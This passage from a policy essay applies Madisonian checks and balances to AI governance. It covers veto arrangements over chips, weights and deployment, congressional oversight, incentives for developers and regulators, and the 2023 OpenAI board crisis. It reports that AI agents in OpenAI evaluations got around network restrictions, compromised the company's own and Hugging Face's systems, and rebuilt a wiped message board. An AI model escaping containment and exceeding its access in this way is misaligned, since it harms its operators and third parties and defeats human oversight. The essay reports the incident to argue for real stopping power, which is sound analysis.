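The deployer, such as a hospital or a bank that has built a model into its work, has a narrower power that it can use more often. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) would let developers hold back dangerous models but give deployers the final decision on important actions by an AI system, because deployers know the circumstances and answer for the consequences. A developer with the final decision would have what Wang calls "authority without consequence". The paper recommends Wang's own approach to recording and approving such actions, so it is not neutral, but the laws it compares divide responsibility in roughly this way. The European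 Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models and separately requires those who deploy high-risk systems to assign human overseers, monitor the system and keep its logs. The risk framework of the US standards agency NIST is for any organization that builds or uses AI, but it is voluntary, so it gives nobody the power to block a model or an action.

A deployer's refusal protects the people it serves from one action, but not from another deployer who uses the same model, so it is a poor defense against a developer or government that wants to abuse a system directly. Governments have the broadest formal powers. They can restrict exports, withhold contracts, pass laws and issue orders, such as the US government's shutdown order to Anthropic in June 2026. Outside evaluators have the weakest position. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that they "can look and warn, but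 not stop". Pennsylvania's Council of Censors was in much the same position in 1784.

### Dividing control and duplicating it

The number of companies and governments in this chain is a misleading measure of how well they restrain one another. Three holders may each control a different part of a process, so that it goes ahead only if all of them consent, or each may have everything the process requires, so that any one of them can act alone. The first arrangement makes things harder for someone looking for a willing partner, while the second makes them easier.

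Suppose, for illustration, that three holders each independently refuse an abusive request 80 percent of the time. If all three must consent, the request passes only when each of them makes a mistake or gives way, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of the time. If any one of them can grant it, the request fails only when all three refuse, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2 percent of the time, so it passes 48.8 percent of the time. The request is about sixty times as likely to pass under the second rule, even though each holder is just as likely to refuse it.

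Requiring all three holders to consent can also block legitimate requests. If each holder independently approves 90 percent of them, only 72.9 percent pass.

| Arrangement | Abusive requests that pass | Legitimate requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All three must consent | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Any two must consent | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Any one is enough | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| All three always decide alike | 20% | 90% |

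The bottom row covers holders who all take the same advice or fear the same person. They are effectively one holder, so the rule for combining their votes makes no difference. Even if the three decide alike in only one case in ten and independently in the rest, 2.7 percent of abusive requests pass when all must consent, more than three times as many as with full independence.

When every holder of power must agree, adding holders quickly increases the share of good proposals that get blocked. If each of the thirteen states under the Articles of Confederation had approved good amendments 90 percent of the time, the unanimity rule would still have blocked about three quarters of them. Repeated attempts can also defeat a system that looks very secure. Someone who can make a hundred separate attempts, each with a 0.8 percent chance of success, has a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once,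 so a veto has to remain binding on people who ask again.

Running a frontier AI model takes chips, a data center and weights, so control is divided between these three layers, though several companies can supply most of them. Suppose that each layer has three suppliers, that each supplier refuses an abusive request 80 percent of the time, and that one willing supplier per layer is enough. The request would get through any one layer 48.8 percent of the time and all three 11.6 percent of the time. With only one supplier per layer, it would get through all three 0.8 percent of the time. If instead three companies each owned all three layers, an abuser would need to persuade only one company, and the request would succeed 48.8 percent of the time. Competition between companies that each own the whole chain may be good for prices, but it provides almost no veto over abuse.

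Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same problem among developers, where each company can slow its own work but not the others'. A developer that refuses to build something may lose the work to a rival.

Duplication does protect against a different abuse, unjustified refusal. A sole supplier can cut off a newspaper or an opposition party, but a refusal does much less damage when there are other independent suppliers. So the better arrangement depends on whether wrongful use or wrongful refusal is worse. Ordinary access to AI models probably benefits from having many suppliers who can each say yes. Requiring several people's consent makes more sense for using a frontier model to help seize power, or for handing over its weights.

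### Designs for new veto points

The simplest way to require consent is to make two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic announced such a rule in May 2025, among other security measures. The rule makes it harder for a single employee to steal the weights, but it is a much weaker check on the company itself because both approvers work for the company.

Cryptography can enforce approval without relying on an administrator to follow the rule. A developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several holders, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three holders one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single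 point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems apply the same principle with very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key. To require all three holders, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

If a court or an independent auditor held a share of the decryption key, the company could not decrypt the weights on its own. But once the holders decrypt the weights for one legitimate use, whoever has them can copy them and use the copies without further approval. Requiring approval for each use works only if the weights stay inside hardware that will not release them and no one has kept another copy. Giving outsiders a share of control over frontier weights is still only an idea.

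Aarne and Petrie want to build the veto into AI chips. Their report, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describes chips with an added security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could stop the chip from working unless it has an operating license, which is a digitally signed permission. In the simplest version, each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI compute by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie think this threat would help countries that are behind in AI bargain with the leaders, who might slow down or share their technology. They don't expect regular shutdowns. A narrower veto would cover only large new deployments or training runs that advance the frontier, but it is harder to build because the processor would have to identify them.

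They also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a signature from any one of several major states keeps a chip running, so disabling anyone's chips effectively requires all those states to agree. This protects users from a single hostile government, but it also lets a single friendly government keep an abusive system going. The two versions could use identical hardware and differ only in the rule for combining signatures, which determines whether the states must agree to use AI or to stop it.

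Shared rules raise the same difficulty that Congress faced in 2019. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept changes to their rules only if all participating states, or a large fraction of them, sign. No state could then quietly rewrite the rules for itself. But a state that secretly found a way to break the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign any update that would help the others respond, and so remain the only state free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this risk might lead important states to reject the whole arrangement.

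Countries that distrust each other would also need to trust the chips. One proposal puts two security processors from rival blocs in each device and locks the device if their outputs differ, so that a hidden flaw in one processor can't control the result. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they inspected one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This would help expose a large conspiracy, but it would almost certainly miss a single altered device, which might be all a thief needs to steal a model.

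Existing security chips have some of the necessary features, but most were designed for commercial uses with much weaker attackers in mind. Nobody has built the complete system, and powerful chips without it are already in use. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a government issuing licenses for individual devices would gain considerable power over their users. They suggest limiting the controls to specialized AI chips and always allowing small clusters to run whatever their owners like. The second safeguard resembles a constitutional right because no combination of license holders can take that freedom away.

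Other proposals start with the roles that people and software play. Hamilton Mann, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, applies the three powers of government to algorithms. In *Three Questions for Hamilton Mann, Author of Trias Algorithmica*, an interview with Rosenstein, he argues that some systems now set rules that shape people's behavior, carry out those rules and judge their own results. A hiring system, for example, might choose the criteria for a job, reject applicants who don't meet them and then rate its own decisions as accurate. Mann wants to separate these powers and, in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (2026), calls for practical checks and balances to do it.

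Mann's concern is close to Madison's definition of tyranny. Mann proposes that organizations separate the judging part of a system from the rest. This would be an improvement in many organizations, because a system that evaluates itself can repeat an error in the evaluation. But splitting the software is not enough if one company owns all three parts and can rewrite any of them. Virginia's separation clause failed in much the same way. To be a check in Madison's sense, the judging part would have to belong to someone outside the company who had the power to stop the system.

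In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and businesses. They call these systems actors because they already make decisions with large effects, as states and companies do, but don't claim that AI is conscious or a person. They argue that laws that treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure each miss part of its influence. Their framework tracks five kinds of power among the four actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They propose checks and balances among all four, drawing on the separation of powers and federalism.

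Counting AI as a separate actor can help people notice power that doesn't look like an official decision, such as a widely used model's influence over what people read. It is riskier when the purpose is to find a check, because a model that does what its developer tells it adds to the developer's power. Counting that model as a fourth independent holder of power would be the mistake in the bottom row of the table above. The framework is conceptual and assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. It can't stop anything unless people have specific powers of refusal.

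*Who Can Say No?* asks for this power to block. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the action while stopping can still change the outcome. They want those people to be held accountable if they fail to do so. They distinguish technical control, which concerns whether a system can be stopped at all, from institutional control, which concerns whether someone has the information, authority, independence and time to stop it. Before a rocket launch, controllers at each station report in turn, and one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch. In the terms of the calculation, a launch requires everyone's consent.

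The main example shows why the authority to stop is not enough. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so anyone with the authority to halt the evaluations in May would have lacked the reason to. The first intervention also didn't last. OpenAI wiped a message board that the agents had been using and restarted the evaluations, but the agents built a new board within days.

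Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a company to name the person who owns each important decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish a number that others can measure, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop under independent observation. They say a company that has never stopped anything should admit it. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, since a challenge that changes a decision early may make a stop unnecessary. They also say the person who objects needs protection, and cite the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker may pull to halt the factory without fear of punishment.

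The proposal has three steps. A company would first publish who holds which powers, which it can do without waiting for its competitors. A contract would later give an outside supervisor the authority to stop a system, and a law would eventually make the arrangement binding. For now, the proposal calls only for publication. This would not give anyone a new power to refuse, but a company would find it harder to describe an adviser as a check, because it would have to state whether the adviser can stop anything and when someone last tested that power.

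## The motive to block

A person with the power to stop something may not want to use it. House Republicans sustained Trump's veto of the Colorado pipeline bill a month after letting the same bill pass without objection. Madison's design depends on officeholders who would rather defend their office's powers than please an ally who is taking them.

### The interest of the man

When Madison demanded that "the interest of the man" be tied to the rights of the office, he assumed that officeholders would want influence and get most of it from their office, so they would feel any loss of its powers as their own.

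The assumption fits a president better than a member of Congress. A president who gains a power holds all of it, while 435 representatives share whatever the House keeps. Suppose that control over some program is worth 435 to the whole House, or 1 to each member, and that a member who opposes the president loses 1.5, perhaps by provoking a challenger in the next primary. If 218 members resist, they save the House 435 and lose a total of 327. But each of them loses 1.5 to save 1, so each would rather let others resist.

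Madison also saw a use for friendly ties between departments. To remedy the executive's weakness, he suggested connecting it with the weaker chamber of the legislature, which might then support the executive's rights without becoming "too much detached" from the legislature's own. Political parties later connected the president to both chambers, much more tightly than Madison had proposed.

### Loyalty to the party

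In their 2006 article *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes made the best-known argument that officeholders mostly defend their party rather than their branch, which Madison had expected them to defend. On this view, Congress checks the president when the other party controls at least one chamber, and largely stops when the president's party controls both. According to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they pointed out that one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. If they are right, the check has been weak for most of American history.

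Levinson and Pildes didn't expect the courts to check the president when Congress didn't. Judges generally uphold a president's action if Congress authorized it or silently accepted it, and a friendly Congress will usually do one or the other. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court accepted Congress's 2001 authorization of military force as a sufficient basis for military detentions. They concluded that strongly independent judicial review may be possible "only when least necessary". Among other reforms, they proposed giving the minority party its own investigative powers, such as the power to issue subpoenas, so that a party with a motive to investigate the president would be able to do so.

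### Counting investigations

Later research supports much of this. In an article for the website Good Authority, the political scientists Doug Kriner and Eric Schickler describe a study of every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, covering nearly 12,000 days of hearings. Congress investigated more when different parties held the two branches, especially when the parties were far apart on policy. Kriner and Schickler argue that this is because most members' chances of reelection depend on how voters see their party's president, so an investigation that hurts the president also hurts members of the president's party.

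David Parker and Matthew Dull studied congressional investigations from 1947 to 2004 and found a narrower effect. According to the summary in LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), divided government made investigations more frequent and longer in the House, but not in the Senate. The summary gives no cause, but senators may depend less on the president's popularity because they serve six-year terms and represent whole states.

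*How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) compares House oversight before and after the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat in January 2021. Democrats controlled the House from 2019 to 2022, so a change in the majority's behavior is more likely to reflect who was president.

| House committees | 2019–20, Republican president | 2021–22, Democratic president |
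|---|---|---|
| Hearings overseeing the executive branch | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of committees' public letters | 63% | 32% |
| Federal agency staff among witnesses at oversight hearings | 43% | 51% |

Committees also sent about three times as many oversight letters in the first period. Some of that gap comes from the pandemic, which pushed committees from hearings to letters in 2020. But the totals for 2021 and 2022 include letters from the committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. That committee alone sent more than 30 percent of the House's oversight letters in 2021, and much of its work concerned the former president, a Republican. The House's scrutiny of the sitting president therefore fell further than the totals suggest.

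The same thing happened with the parties reversed. The House Oversight Committee's *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025) reports 141 hearings in 2023 and 2024, about 70 a year, when Republicans ran the committee and a Democrat was president. In 2025, with a Republican president, the committee held more than 50. Its *Chairman Comer Releases Oversight Committee Accomplishments for 2025* lists among its achievements investigations of former president Joe Biden's use of an autopen, his climate spending, and mayors and governors who limited cooperation with immigration enforcement. In *7 ways Congress should sharpen its oversight in 2026* (2026), the watchdog group POGO complained that much of Congress's oversight in 2025 had focused on partisan disputes or the previous administration.

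Party control is much less closely tied to how many laws Congress passes. In 2025 Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, yet the House took only 362 votes, the fewest in a non-election year since 1990, according to Firstpost. The only year since 2001 in which Congress had enacted fewer bills was 2023, when the parties shared control. In *Non-Party Government*, Curry and Lee examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions behind recent laws were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s, although the parties had become far more cohesive. A party that controls both chambers and the presidency still struggles to legislate by itself, but it can stop investigating its own president much more easily, because that takes no votes from the other party.

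### Is party the whole story?

Kriner and Schickler's history contains an exception: from 1937 to 1980, Congress regularly investigated alleged executive misconduct even when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Martin Dies and Howard Smith, both Democratic chairmen, investigated agencies that Franklin Roosevelt's administration had built up, and Senator J. William Fulbright attacked his fellow Democrat Lyndon Johnson's military interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. A coalition of southern Democrats and Republicans held considerable power in both chambers in those years, so a chairman could oppose a president of his own party and have plenty of allies.

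In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) draws a general argument from conflicts of this kind. Scholars who focused on rivalry between parties instead of between Madison's branches overlooked fights within parties, which also restrain presidents. Elinson rejects the idea that partisanship is a fixed identity. Rules on campaign money and candidate selection determine how far members can depart from their party, so changing those rules can change their motive to block the president. In an earlier draft, which analyzed the impeachments of Presidents Bill Clinton and Trump, Elinson wrote that divided government "has yet to yield a sustained defense of legislative prerogatives".

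This seems right, and it exposes a weakness in the investigation counts, which measure how often Congress attacks a president. A party can do that for years without recovering any power for Congress. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) makes a similar distinction. Legislators who accept an action from their own president and call it unconstitutional when the next one does it are not defending Congress. They strengthen their own president, even if they may limit the next one. This is a fair account of what Madison wanted, but it gives little reason to reject Levinson and Pildes's description of what usually happens.

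Some defenders of Madison blame the ambitions of members of Congress. The political writer Yuval Levin has argued that Congress is weak because its members want it to be, since many of them use it as a platform to build a personal following. On this view, members are as ambitious as Madison expected, but their ambitions no longer depend on the powers of their office. A member can become famous by denouncing a president's decision that Congress could have prevented. Levin wants members to reassert themselves as legislators, but exhortation alone is unlikely to work if they advance their careers by doing something else. Pildes made that objection in 2006, when he called for changing the legal and institutional setting members act in.

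### Spending and tariffs, 2025 and 2026

Trump's second term tested these arguments on spending and import taxes, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. In 2025 his party controlled both chambers, and Roll Call's *A most consequential year for Congress* concluded that Congress had ceded many of its responsibilities to the executive.

Under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel spending may ask Congress to agree and withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress decides. In 2025 the administration made such a request so late in the budget year that more than $4 billion in foreign aid expired before Congress acted, a maneuver known as a pocket rescission. The Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead. It said the administration had made a sufficient showing that the law did not allow the lawsuit challenging the cancellation, but did not decide whether pocket rescissions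 are legal.

On 25 September 2026, five days before the budget year ended, Trump again asked Congress to cancel funding, this time $810 million. The largest part, $567 million, was for refugee resettlement, according to *Trump's $810 Million in Funding Cuts Are Unconstitutional* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, said the maneuver was illegal. The White House budget director, Russ Vought, dismissed its opinion as partisan. Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reported that the House was in recess until after the elections and had no practical way to consider the request in time.

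Inaction is normally Congress's best defense on spending, but in a pocket rescission it helps the president. Congress has already approved the money, which lapses unspent if Congress does nothing for a few more days. The maneuver is therefore especially effective against a Congress with little motive to resist.

Some members did have a motive to block the cancellation. Members of both parties on the committees that write spending laws criticized it, including Susan Collins, the Republican who chaired the Senate's committee. Their influence comes from deciding where money goes, so they personally lose influence when a president can cancel their decisions. Madison predicted this reaction, and it crossed party lines, as Elinson would expect. However, it came from the few members who had the most to lose, and it didn't stop the cancellation.

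The Supreme Court defended Congress's power over tariffs after Congress itself had not acted. Trump had declared the trade deficit a national emergency and used a 1977 emergency law to tax imports from most countries. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled against him six to three, in a split that crossed ideological lines (Popli, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*). The government had to refund importers. Monthly revenue from import taxes fell from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March 2026.

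Levinson and Pildes claim that courts are independent enough to check national majorities only when the parties share control. The ruling counts against this claim, because six justices ruled against the president on a central policy while his party held both elected branches. The foreign aid order fits their claim better, so the courts' record in these two years is mixed.

The ruling also left the president other ways to impose tariffs. In *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*, Wiseman (2026) describes how Trump first imposed a 10 percent tariff under a 1974 trade law that allows such tariffs for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. Lawmakers were unlikely to do so shortly before an election in which voters were unhappy about prices. Inaction worked in Congress's favor here, but another section of the same law sets no such deadline. It lets a president tax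 imports from countries that trade unfairly, and the administration began using it. In *Trump administration employs new legal paths for tariffs after Supreme Court defeat*, Kurtzleben (2026) reported that by 25 July, the day after the temporary tariffs were due to expire, the administration was using several new legal routes for tariffs.

These episodes suggest that when the people who hold a check have only a weak motive to use it, designers should make the check take effect unless its holders act. An executive's power is safer if it lapses unless the holders renew it than if it continues until they object.

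### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They had at least 258 House seats by 22 November (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority*, 2026) and 53 Senate seats in an early count (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check*, 2026). The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the election has not yet changed who can issue a subpoena. CBS News expected a clash with the administration over oversight (*Democrats retake House majority after 4 years*, 2026), and the research on investigations supports that expectation.

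The new majorities can refuse to fund programs, reject nominees and impeach officials without any Republican votes. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and if every member votes, the 258 representatives are 32 short and the 53 senators are 14 short. Removing a president from office also takes two-thirds of the Senate. The most consequential checks therefore still depend on Republicans willing to oppose their own president.

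Those Republicans could draw mixed lessons from the elections. In the Texas primary, Trump backed Ken Paxton against the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn. Paxton won the nomination but lost the seat to a Democrat. In Maine, Collins lost to a Democrat even though she had opposed the spending cancellations. Local causes surely mattered in both states, but a senator could reasonably conclude that defying the president risks the nomination and does not guarantee reelection.

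The next two years should also help distinguish between the two theories. A party that only wants to damage Trump can hold hearings, but one that wants to recover Congress's control of spending has to pass a ban on pocket rescissions that would also bind the next Democratic president. Hearings alone would fit Levinson and Pildes, while a ban would be closer to what Madison hoped for.

### Competitors have no office to defend

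Congress has at least been assigned a role, but it has so far done little with that role on AI. On 29 September 2026, the day of the Government Accountability Office's opinion, a Roll Call headline described Congress as continuing its "back-seat role" while AI executives visited the White House. The Speaker of the House stood beside Trump at a briefing with the heads of Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX.

Fierce competition among the companies that control chips, data centers and models is only a partial substitute for the ambition that can lead a senator to defend a limit on power. A developer would probably fight an order that reserved scarce chips for its competitor. But companies compete for customers and have no jurisdiction to defend, as officeholders do. If a developer helps an official spy on journalists, its competitors lose nothing, and if it refuses, one of them may bid for the work and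 profit from the refusal.

A cloud provider has an especially awkward choice when the abuser is its largest customer. In an invented example, the customer's contract will bring the provider a profit of 50, and the provider could earn 30 by renting the same computers to others, so refusing costs it 20. If it keeps serving the customer and the abuse becomes public, it will lose 40 in fines and lost business. With a 25 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss is 10, so the provider does better by continuing to serve the customer, however much the abuse harms people outside the contract.

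The provider would refuse if the chance of exposure rose above one half, or if other buyers would pay more than 40 for the computers. So legal liability, outside investigators and a shortage of computing power make refusal more likely. Long contracts like those Anthropic has signed make it less likely. Cutting off one customer may also frighten the others, but the provider can reassure them by acting under a published rule.

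A developer faces a similar choice when dealing with a government. If it defers, it may win contracts, export licenses and gentle regulation, and avoid becoming a target, while the people whose rights the government violates suffer most of the harm. Officials also have reasons to accommodate developers because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, governments depend on AI companies for their own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle on terms that harm the public, and an agency head whom the president can fire has even less reason to object.

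### How rivals profit from silence

Two developers can collude without meeting in secret. Suppose each knows that the other is helping officials break the law. Each earns 2 a year from its own arrangement as long as neither exposes the other. A developer that exposes the other wins 6 in new business at once, but the other retaliates and both arrangements end. Let *d* be the value today of a profit of 1 next year. Staying silent forever is worth 2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 6 whenever *d* is above two thirds and reaches 20 at *d* = 0.9.

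Patient companies that expect to keep dealing with each other are well placed to collude, even though they compete for customers. Knowing about each other's misconduct makes their collusion more stable, because each can punish the other for reporting it. A newcomer with no share in the profits has a much better reason to report it, as does an employee who can do so without losing a career. Adding more companies helps prevent collusion only if some refuse to take part.

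The same logic explains why Congress may tolerate a president's encroachment. Members of the president's party can benefit from what the president does with the power, even though Congress loses authority.

### Who would slow down first?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories spoke publicly about the pace of AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves frontier capabilities, and promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives".

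Rosenbacke and colleagues, who collected these statements, argue that a company that pauses alone may lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer, because it cannot slow its competitors. Investors add to the pressure because they have paid for growth that depends on speed. Amodei thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far companies in democracies could slow down, and that more ambitious global agreements were unlikely.

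Developers can't slow one another. Chip suppliers, cloud providers and governments have some means to slow developers, but may have little commercial or political reason to do so.

It is also unclear what kind of problem the developers face. Suppose two laboratories each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and a laboratory that slows alone gets 0. The answer then depends on what a laboratory gets by racing while the other slows.

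| Value of racing alone | When slowing down pays | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | If the chance that the other slows is above one half | A credible promise from the other |
| 4 | Never | A penalty above 1 for racing |

In the first row, each laboratory prefers to slow down if the other does too. If the other slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so slowing is better when *p* exceeds one half. Public statements can help by raising *p*. In the second row, racing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which is always more than 3*p*. Each laboratory would prefer to keep racing and overtake the other if it slowed, so sincere worry about the pace is not enough to make either slow down.

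The September statements fit either row, since an executive in the second row could also call for everyone to slow down. The promise of access for evaluators is more informative because a company has to give something up to keep it and can do so without the others. Evaluators who work inside the laboratories might also notice when a laboratory breaks an agreement on pace, but they couldn't penalize it without further powers.

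An agreement to slow down would also need careful limits, because the laboratories would have to share information and hold back products together, as cartels do. A public agreement with an outside enforcer would make it harder for them to use their meetings to protect their profits or make a joint deal with a government.

### Giving someone a reason to refuse

Commercial rivalry supplies the motive unreliably, so it may be better to create positions whose holders gain by using a check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose decision records that move in this direction. Before carrying out an important decision, the company would record who had supplied the evidence and who had challenged it. If a manager overrode a warning and harm followed, a public review would identify that manager. The challenger's pay and promotion would not depend on the decision going through.

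This adds a personal downside to saying yes, which most companies' incentives currently lack. It does less to reward saying no. A senator who resists a president keeps a valuable power, whereas a challenger inside a laboratory may gain only a clear conscience and face difficulty at work. An outside supervisor with the authority to stop a system would have a stronger motive to block it, because anyone who ignored the supervisor's orders would weaken the supervisor's own office.

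Such a supervisor could refuse too often. Someone who takes the blame for every accident and gets no credit for useful work has good reason to block everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging each decision by the evidence available at the time, so that a reasonable approval remains defensible even if it turns out badly.

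## Independence from the power being checked

A supervisor with the power and a reason to stop an AI system will still hesitate if the company can end the supervisor's contract. Madison wanted each department to have a will of its own, which depends on who chooses its members, who pays them and who can remove them.

### Appointment, pay and tenure

Madison thought the members of one department should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another. Federal judges are the main exception, because the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. Madison accepted this for two reasons. Judges need unusual qualifications, so they should be chosen by the method that best finds qualified people. They also hold their posts permanently, which soon destroys "all sense of dependence" on whoever appointed them.

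The second reason is that tenure can substitute for separate election. A new judge may feel grateful to the president, but the president can't take the job back. Virginia's legislature controlled its judges through their pay, and the Constitution prevents Congress from doing the same. Congress may not cut a judge's salary, and it may neither raise nor cut a president's during the term.

A good check depends on the public but not on those it restrains. Madison wanted officials to depend on the public because he considered that dependence the "primary controul" on government. Even judges have an indirect link to the public, through the elected officials who appoint them.

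### Who can fire a regulator?

In the twentieth century, Congress gave some regulators a weaker version of the judges' protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, has five members who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The law let the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit on removal in 1935, and dozens of agencies have similar ones.

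In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged none of those faults, and instead told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces them and sues companies. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he argued, the president must be able to fire the people who use it. Roberts could cite Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that the power of removal preserves a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president, and from the president to the community. On this view an independent commissioner weakens the public's control, because voters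 can't remove the commissioner or anyone with the power to fire the commissioner.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed but worried about what the president had gained. Congress had also given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it expected their heads to be independent. The president now controls those powers too, and Gorsuch quoted Madison's warning in *Federalist 47* against gathering all powers in the same hands. He wrote that a business out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency but not a coordinated attack by several. Congress gave these powers away by simple majority, but a president would probably veto an attempt to take them back, so recovering them may require two thirds of each chamber.

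Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent argued that for most of the country's history, Congress and presidents had together kept some government work separate from partisan politics. She thought the ruling treated the president's duty to carry out the laws as permission to defy them.

Madison's 1789 speech supports Roberts's view of who should control an executive officer. But *Federalist 51* assumes that a president holds mainly executive power, and the agencies hold much more than that. Gorsuch's position fits both of Madison's arguments best, though it depends on courts or Congress taking the other powers away from the president, which neither has yet done.

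The Court made one exception the same day. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while she contests the removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority upheld the governors' protection because the bank follows the tradition of two early national banks, which were also free of full presidential control. The president must give a governor notice and a hearing, and courts can keep the governor in office during the lawsuit. Protection against dismissal is much weaker if a president can remove an official before the courts rule. Slaughter lacked that protection during her lawsuit, because the Supreme Court suspended a lower court's order reinstating her.

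The exception is unlikely to protect an independent AI regulator, which would have no obvious eighteenth-century precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other options for Congress, such as requiring a supermajority of commissioners for any action. If a five-member commission needed four votes and the president's party held three seats, at least one vote would have to come from the other party. Such a rule would make it harder for a president to use a regulator against opponents. But a president who dislikes regulation could easily disable the commission by firing the minority members and leaving their seats empty, because it would then have too few votes to act.

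### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's founders tried to create an independent check inside a company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit's board in control. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had to accept that the founding charter "always comes first". The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking the investors.

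OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an account based on insiders, reports that one grievance concerned safety approvals. Altman had told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

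Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, hired Altman within days of his dismissal. Zahn (2023), in *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, reported that nearly 600 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board, and Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recounts that he came back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

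The directors were formally independent and had a clear legal power to choose the chief executive, but they depended heavily on employees who sided with the man they had fired. The company was worth little without its staff, and Microsoft's offer made it easy for them to leave, since they could expect to keep the same boss and colleagues at a richer employer. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of a nearly empty company.

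Another possibility is that the board argued its case badly. It failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, and it complained about his candor without identifying a rule that outsiders could see he had broken. OpenAI's staff therefore lacked the kind of public signal that lets people coordinate in Weingast's model. A better explanation might have won some of them over, but a check that works only when the staff agree is much weaker than a court, which can rule against a popular official and remain in place.

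### What OpenAI's nonprofit kept

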